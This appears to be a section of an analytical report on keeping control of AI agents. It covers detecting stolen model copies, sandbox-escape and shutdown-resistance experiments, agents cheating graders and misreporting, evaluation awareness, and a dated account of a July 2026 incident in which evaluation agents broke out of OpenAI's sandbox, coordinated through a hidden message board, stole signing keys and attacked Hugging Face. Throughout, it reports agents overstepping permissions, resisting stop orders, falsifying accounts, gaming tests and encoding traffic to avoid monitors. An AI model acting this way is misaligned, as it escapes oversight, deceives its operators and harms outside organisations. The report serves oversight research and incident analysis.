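The shadow-API study set this test to reject an identical service 5% of the time, so an operator using it to search for copies of its own model would miss 5% of exact copies. The false-positive rate is not fixed in advance, because it depends on how different the other models are and how many answers the operator collects. With too few answers, the test can't distinguish any two models, and every machine looks like a copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns for a similar reason that a pass does not certify that a service is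 faithful.

The test is also sensitive to changes that a thief is likely to make. *Model Equality Testing* includes quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits, in its data because a customer may want to know whether a provider has substituted a cheaper version. An operator that used the test to look for a compressed stolen model could get the result "different" and wrongly conclude that the machine was not running the stolen model.

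### Comparing the weights themselves

If the operator, a hosting company or the police can obtain the suspect's files, they can compare the weights directly. An exact copy has the same cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. Changing a single bit changes the hash, so a mismatch proves only that the files are not identical.

The examiner then compares the two models layer by layer, for instance by calculating the correlation between their weights. For unrelated models, the correlation should be close to zero. In a layer with a million weights, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.001, so even 0.05 would be far more than chance could explain. Ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation change most weights only slightly, so the correlation should remain high.

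Merging models by averaging their weights weakens the correlation between the result and each original. An equal mixture of two models with independent weights of similar magnitude would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each. In practice, merged models usually share a base, so the correlation shows that models are related more easily than it shows whose version went into the mixture. The examiner must also allow for models whose parts have been reordered, because a simple comparison would miss the match.

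The table shows what to expect from each method. Except for the finding on customised models, the entries follow from how the methods work, not from measured error rates.

| Method | Access needed | Fine-tuning | Quantisation | Merging | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answers | Secret prompts, planted before the leak, and the suspect's replies | May erase them | Likely to leave most intact | May weaken them | Usually loses them |
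| Similarity of answers | Replies from the suspect, the operator's model and unrelated models | Similarity usually remains | Similarity remains if damage is small | Similar to several parents | May cause a false alarm |
| Equality of answers | Many replies from both models under the same settings | Reports a difference | Can report a difference | Reports a difference | Reports a difference |
| Comparison of weights | Both sets of files | Relationship remains clear | Relationship remains clear | Relationship is weaker | Finds no relationship |

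### Files that raise an alarm

All of these methods require the operator to find the suspect machine first, whereas a canary can lead the operator to it. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how engineers add code to a model file that looks up a unique internet address when somebody loads the model, which triggers an alert. They can put the code into a model whose use they want to track, or into a decoy that no authorised person has a reason to open. A well-placed decoy should cause few false alarms and could considerably shorten the time to detect a break-in.

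NVIDIA demonstrates this for files in the Pickle format, which can run code when they load. The company recommends safer formats that don't, so an operator that follows the advice for its real models can't put this kind of alarm into them. The alert also works only if the machine that loads the file is connected to the internet. The absence of an alert could mean that nobody took the file, that nobody has loaded it yet, or that somebody loaded it offline. An alert from a decoy shows that an intruder reached that folder, but not whether the real weights were taken.

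### False alarms in a large search

Suppose an operator tests 10,000 suspect machines, ten of which run copies of its model. A test with 99% sensitivity finds 9.9 of the ten on average. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 machines that have no copy, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it raises about one false alarm for every ten real ones.

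A second test of the flagged machines helps if it makes different mistakes. It would leave about ten true alarms and one false alarm if its error rates matched the first test's. But if the 100 false alarms come from models built on the same public base, a second test of similarity will probably repeat most of them. Planted answers or a comparison of weights would then be a better follow-up.

Showing that a test's false-positive rate is low enough takes many trials. By the rule of three, the test must be run on 300 unrelated models without a false alarm to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. For a rate below 0.01%, it must be run on 30,000. Many of the models in public repositories descend from a few families, so they don't count as independent trials. An operator that plants answers can calculate the probability of an accidental match without testing thousands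 of models, provided it picks the expected replies at random and keeps them secret.

### What the operator can do with a match

A match shows the operator that a copy exists at a particular address. It seldom shows what the copy is doing for other users, and it doesn't give the operator credentials for the machine. A cloud provider can switch off a machine it owns, but it may first ask for evidence. An operator that relied on planted answers might have to reveal some of its secret prompts, and it should not rely on the revealed prompts in later searches. To switch off a private machine, the operator needs the owner's agreement or help from a court or the police.

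The copy keeps running while a hosting company processes a request. If that takes two days, an agent as fast as those in Air and colleagues' tests would have time for at least 48 attempts to copy itself. Switching off the first machine would not affect any copies that had succeeded.

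## Experiments on whether agents and subagents stay within instructions

An agent can ignore its instructions while the operator still holds every server, key and copy of the weights. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job that had stopped producing useful results. The model shut down every similar job on the system, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful. According to a footnote on the model's sandbox, the computer the agent controlled was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights.

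Experiments measure this kind of control as a share of instances or runs. They count how many agents keep to their permissions, how many stop when told to, and how many report truthfully what they have done. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) calls what such tests measure a propensity, whereas most replication experiments measured a capability. In a propensity test, testers give the agent an ordinary task and observe whether it oversteps unprompted, so the result depends heavily on the situation they build.

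### Permission tests in weakened sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Testers can leave a gap in it on purpose and watch whether the agent uses it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's results for its newest model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. The difference between the two newer models means little, since testers would need more than 100,000 runs of each to detect it reliably. The fall from 39% is too large to be chance in any test of reasonable size.

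The figures probably come from Siren, a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release, or from an earlier version of it. The agent receives a routine task, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 26 environments and that the tasks are ordinary software work.

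Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox and misusing what is there. For the newer models, Faisal gives rates of 21–32% for reaching outside and 0.6–1.6% for misuse. Neither range includes 3.1%, so that figure must use a somewhat different definition or set of scenarios. Anthropic has reason to emphasise the lower rate, because it is better evidence of the model's intentions. But an operator that relies on the sandbox to keep agents away from customer data has already lost part of its control when an agent reaches outside, whatever the agent does next.

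O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested three remedies: describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, checking each action before it runs, and giving the agent a tool for reporting gaps. These measures made agents reach outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. A 96% reduction would lower a rate of 32% to about 1.3%. The result of a permission test therefore depends on the model's instructions and tools as well as the model itself, so an operator that omits the remedies can't rely on the lower rate.

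Siren's scenarios are designed to be tempting, so its rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 provides some evidence on ordinary use. Internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched subagents with their permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

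A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. If a task takes 300 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of violating an instruction, about 3% of tasks contain at least one violation. The true share would be lower if violations cluster in a few tasks, and higher if the monitoring misses many violations. The table therefore separates rates by unit.

| Behaviour | Model | Rate | Share of |
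|---|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5 | 39% | Test scenarios |
| The same | Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Test scenarios |
| The same | Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Test scenarios |
| Reached outside the sandbox | Newer Claude models | 21–32% | Siren scenarios |
| Misused what was there | Newer Claude models | 0.6–1.6% | Siren scenarios |
| Worked around or disabled checks | Mythos 5.1 | Under 0.01% | Monitored completions |

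AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. The rate is weak evidence about office work because the exercise asked for hacking, but nobody had designed the opportunities for violations as bait.

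### Whether models accept a stop order

In the best-known shutdown tests, from 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research had models work through simple problems on a computer that would soon turn itself off. The models had enough access to interfere with the shutdown. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 did so in seven of 100 runs, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The team's paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), covered more models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, and found interference in up to 97% of runs.

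Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that this showed a drive for self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they argued that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more. When the two researchers specified that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. The Palisade team also varied the wording and agreed that clarity made a difference, but some models still interfered after being explicitly told not to. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though operators put their standing rules in the system prompt.

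The agent keeps running whatever its motive, so the dispute about motive matters less for measuring control than for restoring it. If the cause is ambiguity, the operator can rewrite the instructions. If the model understands the order and resists it, it needs different training or stricter limits. An auditor could test stop orders in two forms, one that states its priority clearly and one that copies what the operator's staff would actually send in a night-time emergency. A large difference between the results would mean that the operator should improve its emergency procedure before blaming the model.

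Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that the model resisted stopping an attack in new tests. An agent that persists with an attack might still accept being switched off, so this result can't replace a shutdown test.

Subagents make a stop order harder to test. Suppose an order has to pass from the main agent through two levels of subagents, and each agent obeys it and passes it on 95% of the time. The chance that every agent in a given chain stops is 0.95³, or about 86%. A test of only the main agent would give 95%. The operator can end the processes from outside instead of relying on the agents to obey, but only on machines it controls. If an agent runs on a customer's laptop, the operator may have to rely on it to obey the order.

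### Whether agents report truthfully

An operator can't inspect everything its agents do, so it often relies on their own accounts. The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that the model was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task, but more likely to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in about 10% of runs on average on a benchmark of cheating, while Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%. When peralice skimmed the runs marked as cheating, the runs first looked like grader mistakes. On closer inspection, the model had stated that its solutions used certain numbers, but the code contained slightly different ones that materially changed what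 the solutions did.

An overall honesty rate can be high even when agents conceal every violation. If 3% of agents break a rule and all of them conceal it, while the other 97% report accurately, then 97% of reports are true, but they detect none of the violations (a sensitivity of zero). Testers therefore need to measure how often agents that have broken a rule report it truthfully, which takes many runs when violations are rare. With a violation rate of 3.1%, 1,000 runs would supply only about 31 relevant cases.

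### Why agents fail together

Testing agents one at a time can't show whether their failures are independent, which affects how often they all fail together. Suppose an operator has three agents check each piece of work, and each misses 2% of frauds. If their failures are independent, all three miss eight frauds per million. But if one agent's failure raises the next agent's failure rate to 40%, all three miss 3,200 per million (0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4), which is 400 times as many.

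A case study from Google DeepMind shows how one agent's cheating can spread to others that share its work. The researchers gave 100 agents mathematical problems to prove and told them not to cheat, but 14% cheated anyway, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The technology site tbreak reports that in the first documented run, the agents solved 37 problems genuinely, then used the flaw to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. Nearly half of the accepted results were therefore suspect, a much larger share than the 14% of agents that cheated.

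About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for instance by auditing the false proofs or warning others. They could not stop the cheating because nobody had given them any means of enforcement. Somebody reading their complaints might have noticed the problem quickly, but detection alone did not shorten the time to stop.

Observational evidence can exaggerate how much agents influence one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so its readers may have been more inclined to cheat from the start. An experimenter could separate the board's influence from this prior inclination by randomly choosing which agents are shown a way to cheat. The same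 design could test whether agents also copy permission breaches, such as using an outside credential.

Agents in the same network can influence each other, so an auditor can't treat them as independent samples. If a test uses 20,000 agents in networks of 250, an auditor who wants to know how often cheating takes over a whole network has only 80 observations. A low cheating rate among thousands of agents tested separately gives even less information, since none of those agents had a neighbour. Tests should therefore use groups of the size and structure that the operator intends to deploy, and report both the average failure rate and how often a large share of a group fails.

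Whether cheating spreads also depends on how many agents see one another's work. Suppose each agent newly exposed to cheating has a 40% chance of starting to cheat. If each cheating agent exposes two new agents, it leads to 0.8 more cheating agents on average and the cheating tends to die out, whereas with three the average is 1.2 and it tends to spread. The real threshold would also depend on how many cheating neighbours each agent has, but an operator could test whether limiting what agents see of one another's work keeps cheating contained.

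### What a test shows if the model recognises it

All these rates lose much of their value if models behave better when they suspect a test. In AISI's pre-deployment testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The effect on inference can be large. Let v be the violation rate in the whole test and a the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Then the rate in the remaining runs can be as high as

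v / (1 − a)

which assumes that the model never breaks a rule when it is suspicious. With v at 3.1% and no suspicion, the limit is 3.1%. If a is 96%, the limit is 78%. The 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, so this is not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves. It shows how little a good score can rule out when almost every run arouses suspicion.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic reviewed its own audit transcripts with tools that read a model's internal states, and scored how far awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the formula, 43% would give a limit of only 5.4%. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of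 whether awareness makes the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Two experiments on whether telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour seem to conflict. In one scenario designed to tempt a model to cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found no significant change when they simply told an agent that it was being evaluated, as reported in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling the agent the test's correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered the rate.

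The wording may explain part of the difference, because the line peralice used announces a test and also hints that the test measures behaviour. The experiment was also a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Together, the experiments suggest that auditors should worry more about whether a model has guessed what a test is for than about whether it says "this is a test".

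Hsu and Arnesen also found, unexpectedly, that all six models they studied at OpenAI did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's objective. A test can therefore understate control as well as overstate it. But the comparison requires real decisions that match those in the test, and the most dangerous situations may be too rare in ordinary use to have a match.

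Models do not always behave well when they recognise a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Apollo Research's evaluation of Meta's model Muse Spark. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", yet still took covert actions. A violation is still evidence of a problem when the model recognises the test, but a result with no violations becomes hard to interpret.

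Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, and either could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

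### How evaluators respond

One response is to make tests look like real work. Igor Ivanov, who designs alignment evaluations, argues that it doesn't matter if a model always suspects a test, as long as it can't tell tests from deployment, because it would then behave the same way in both. He reports building evaluations that models could not distinguish from production data. Such a result may not last. Fable 5.1 hardly reacted to peralice's added line, and Fable 5.2 appeared only about ten weeks later.

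*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing information about specific evaluations and oversight mechanisms from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam admits that the argument relies heavily on intuition and needs experiments. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small training run in which researchers tried filtering at a later stage. They had removed every example that showed awareness of being tested, but awareness still rose during training.

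Models will recognise some tests, so another approach is to measure how much difference this makes. Testers can run the same scenario with several statements about its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and report the range of results instead of a single rate. For Fable 5.2 in peralice's scenario, the range would be 7–34%. OpenAI has also started to track the gap between tests and real use directly.

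To track that gap, the operator has to see what agents do in deployment, which is also becoming harder. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A violation rate measured in deployment is more realistic than one measured in a test, but the operator should report it with the monitor's sensitivity. If a monitor catches half of all violations, a recorded rate of 0.01% means a true rate of about 0.02%. The operator can plant violations to check whether the monitor still catches half after the next model arrives.

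## The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal evaluations of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had left out the filters that normally block hacking requests. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use but with its safeguards on, carried out some of it. No public product was involved, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

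The case is useful for studying partial control because both the agents' actions and the staff's responses are dated, often to the minute. OpenAI published most of these dates in a technical report on 26 August, after the security company CrowdStrike helped it check key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack independently in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but their scope ended on 13 July, so the account of the recovery comes from OpenAI alone.

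### Warnings before the attack

The evaluations ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. Agents could install software through an internal package server, which was connected to the internet. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in this server to make it forward their requests to outside addresses.

Many agents shared the server, so they could also leave files there for one another. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. Other agents began to find such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone stopped a run as a result.

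On 26 June agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator access to the server. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit flaws in software, and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI could see part of the problem that day and had the power to stop it, but the evaluation continued.

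The agents' heavy use of the server made it fail late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought a rebuilt server online, with stricter limits on what agents could request. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

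Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. These failures were weak evidence that the repair worked, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to 63% at 95% confidence. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached a public website.

The response on 5 and 6 July dealt with the server and the credentials but didn't change the research model, and rebuilding the server could not undo the model's training. OpenAI had trained the model while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on.

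### How long OpenAI took to notice

On 8 July the agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server, which about 1,200 of them used over the following days. Two days later they shared 14 Hugging Face credentials they had found in a public dataset. At 04:38 on 11 July they obtained the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how its scoring worked.

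OpenAI reports no alert during the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Responders then found an outside storage account that the agents had been using, and on 20 July they discovered Hugging Face credentials among its files. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials. While independently investigating the same incident, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

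The time to detect depends on which events start and stop the clock.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain administrator access, 26 June | Responders find the compromise, 5 July | 9.0 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| First secrets leave Hugging Face, 11 July | Alert, 19 July | 8.3 days |
| First secrets leave Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 9–10 days |
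| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | About 4 days |
| Alert, 19 July | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 12–36 hours |

The figure of 11.5 days fits the usual definition best, because it starts with the first unauthorised access in that round of evaluations. But agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert of 19 July. If agents had left those systems alone, the alert might have come much later. For the attack on Hugging Face itself, OpenAI's time to detect and time to attribute were both nine to ten days, which is how long it took to learn that its own agents were responsible.

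The result is the opposite under a looser definition that only requires someone at the operator to notice the behaviour. OpenAI had noticed agents leaving notes and reaching the internet six weeks before the July attack. An operator should therefore record both when an employee or sensor first detected a problem and when the people with authority to stop the system learned of it.

Investigators also disagree about some starting times. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the security firm noze, reports that agents were running commands with full privileges on a third party's system from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first confirmed time for such access is 11:34. The difference of seven and a half hours is small in an interval of 11 days, but it would matter a great deal to an operator that aims to detect intrusions within an hour.

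### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security alerts. It detected the attack by correlating several such signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company doesn't give an exact time of detection, but on Thursday 16 July it wrote "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 that Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face therefore took about 2.4 days from the first theft of secrets to detect the intrusion, decide what to do and stop it.

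Even so, most of the activity was over by then. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). By the daily counts noze gives, 94% of these took place before Monday. Several security tools produced signals during the attack, according to noze, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

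The agents' few successful attempts were hidden among thousands of failures, according to a Hugging Face passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. An operator that measures detection by the number of suspicious events it has logged could therefore score well while missing the attack.

The agents had also encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets they had taken, and investigators had to work out the encoding to find the rest. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets found in the first search, the other three quarters would have remained usable. Instead, it started a broader, precautionary replacement of its secrets.

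Hugging Face could close the flaws, rebuild its servers and cancel its credentials, but it had no control over the agents and didn't know which model they ran on. After it shut them out, agents continued to work against OpenAI's own networks until 19 July.

### From the alert to the stop

Responders at OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened during that delay. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine underneath the package server, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. Three minutes before responders began stopping the runs, an agent solved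 one of the assigned hacking tasks in the intended way.

These five and a half hours include the time OpenAI spent investigating and deciding. The time to stop is unknown, because OpenAI doesn't say when it decided to halt the runs or when the last one ended. It reports only that it had fully blocked new launches by 20 July.

Wijk and colleagues found that many runs had ended much earlier, on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and they don't know why. A fall in activity is therefore poor evidence that an operator has used its power to stop agents.

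In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six groups of running programs ("pods") that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, sharply reduced the research environment's outside connections and cut off its access to the package server.

The counts of pods, repositories and accounts are exact, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many other accounts or programs the agents might have left behind, so coverage remains unknown. It began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, which is a sensible response to an incomplete list because a rebuild from clean files also removes accounts that nobody has found, unless someone copies them back from the old storage.

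### A key that could replace the deleted accounts

On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its access tokens. Anyone with this key can issue new administrator credentials that the server will accept. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate evaluation found the stolen key in a part of the server that required no login. The earlier agents had also left code for using it. The new agents issued themselves a credential and regained administrator access.

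They did this before responders removed the 22 accounts, so it doesn't show that the removal failed. But deleting the accounts could not have ended the access by itself, because an agent could have replaced them as long as the server accepted the stolen key. OpenAI doesn't say when the key stopped working, though it would have been of little use to agents in the research environment once OpenAI blocked their access to the server.

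The second group of agents inherited the access without taking part in the theft, so stopping every agent that had stolen the key would not have revoked that access. From 9 July, the agents had also replaced a trusted program in the server's storage with their own, which a test machine could have loaded and run later. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. Like the message in another company's queue in Zhu and Wang's example, the program could have taken effect after the agents that created it had stopped. An audit after such an incident has to search stored files for keys and programs as well as check which accounts and processes are active.

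### A shutdown that missed a checkpoint

By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all workloads involving the family of research models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce outputs) related to the model that had led the attack and to models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't explain what was left to stop if every workload had ended two days earlier. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had found only after the first shutdown.

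The day before, OpenAI (2026) had updated its first public statement to say that the research prototype was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. This may have been accurate, because the update referred to the prototype and not to every related checkpoint. But readers could easily have taken it to mean that the dangerous models were off.

OpenAI describes the checkpoint it found late as "low-traffic". Staff who look for busy services could easily miss such a checkpoint, and its low traffic may keep it off several lists at once. OpenAI doesn't say how it found this one or whether anyone had used it in the preceding six days.

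It also doesn't give the size of the family. Coverage on 23 July was at most 95% if there were 20 checkpoints, and at most 75% if there were four. It is unclear whether the family included the model whose agents had used the stolen key. OpenAI describes that model only as a different internal model related to its then forthcoming Astra.

After the shutdown, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them. It reports no theft of weights. The missing checkpoint was missing from OpenAI's own inventory, so OpenAI could use its other powers over the checkpoint as soon as it knew where it was.

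### What OpenAI plans to change

Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents. It did not use them in the evaluations where the attack began, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

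OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, reducing the time to detect from 11.5 days to 2.2 days or less. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors for its review when it already knew what behaviour to look for. OpenAI also gives no false-positive rate. The monitors depend on accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

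In June, responders traced the alert correctly and still let the evaluation run, so earlier detection would not have been enough. A new rule for how responders act on alerts may therefore matter more than faster detection. Under this rule, they would have to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. For the alert of 19 July, that would have meant a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

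The rule still allows the mistake made in June. Someone who sees a hacking evaluation scanning a network may decide that this is expected and call the alert a false positive. OpenAI is trying to reduce this risk by listing behaviours that always require escalation, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also developing a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type at once and a system that ends a run automatically if nobody answers an alert.

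OpenAI also had not used one of its ways to change the agents' behaviour. In preliminary tests after the incident, models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a public OpenAI product. OpenAI had used simpler instructions in its evaluations. An operator that removes safeguards to measure a model's abilities gives up some control during the test, so it needs stronger ways to monitor and stop the agents while the test runs.

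### OpenAI's four powers on each date

The table shows what the published accounts establish about each power. "Unknown" means OpenAI has not reported whether it had or used the power.

| Date in 2026 | See | Stop | Change | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw some notes and internet access | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 27 June | Saw the message board and network scanning | Could have, but let the evaluation continue | Unknown | Unknown |
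| 5–6 July | Found the compromised server; leaders unaware of the message board | Took the server offline | Set stricter limits on requests; left the model unchanged | Revoked the agents' credentials, but agents were back online on 8 July |
| 8–18 July | No alert reported | Not used; many runs ended on 12 July for unknown reasons | Not used | Not used; Hugging Face revoked its own credentials |
| 19 July | Saw part of the activity from 12:03 | Began at 17:37; time of completion unknown | Unknown | Agents regained administrator access with a stolen key |
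| 20 July | Made the link to Hugging Face | Ended six pods and blocked new runs | Reduced outside connections | Removed 22 accounts; date the stolen key stopped working unknown |
| 23 July | Missed one checkpoint; size of the family unknown | Reported complete, but was not | Unknown | Locked the weights; whether this covered the missed checkpoint is unknown |
| 25 July | Checkpoint apparently still missing | Stopped training and inference for the main model and its derivatives | Halted further training | Unknown for the missed checkpoint |
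| 29 July | Had found the checkpoint; whether others remain is unknown | Shut the checkpoint down | Unknown | Unknown for any copies not yet found |

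## What reviews of past records and outside investigators could establish

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking evaluations for anything similar. It stopped all of these evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents that it had missed when they happened.

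### Anthropic's search of its own evaluations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six, the model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. All six came from exercises in which the model had to find a piece of data hidden on a simulated network. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environments, had left the connection open.

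The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. During the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems ran it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
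- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's time to detect an incident in April was therefore about three to four months, and the victims might never have found out on their own.

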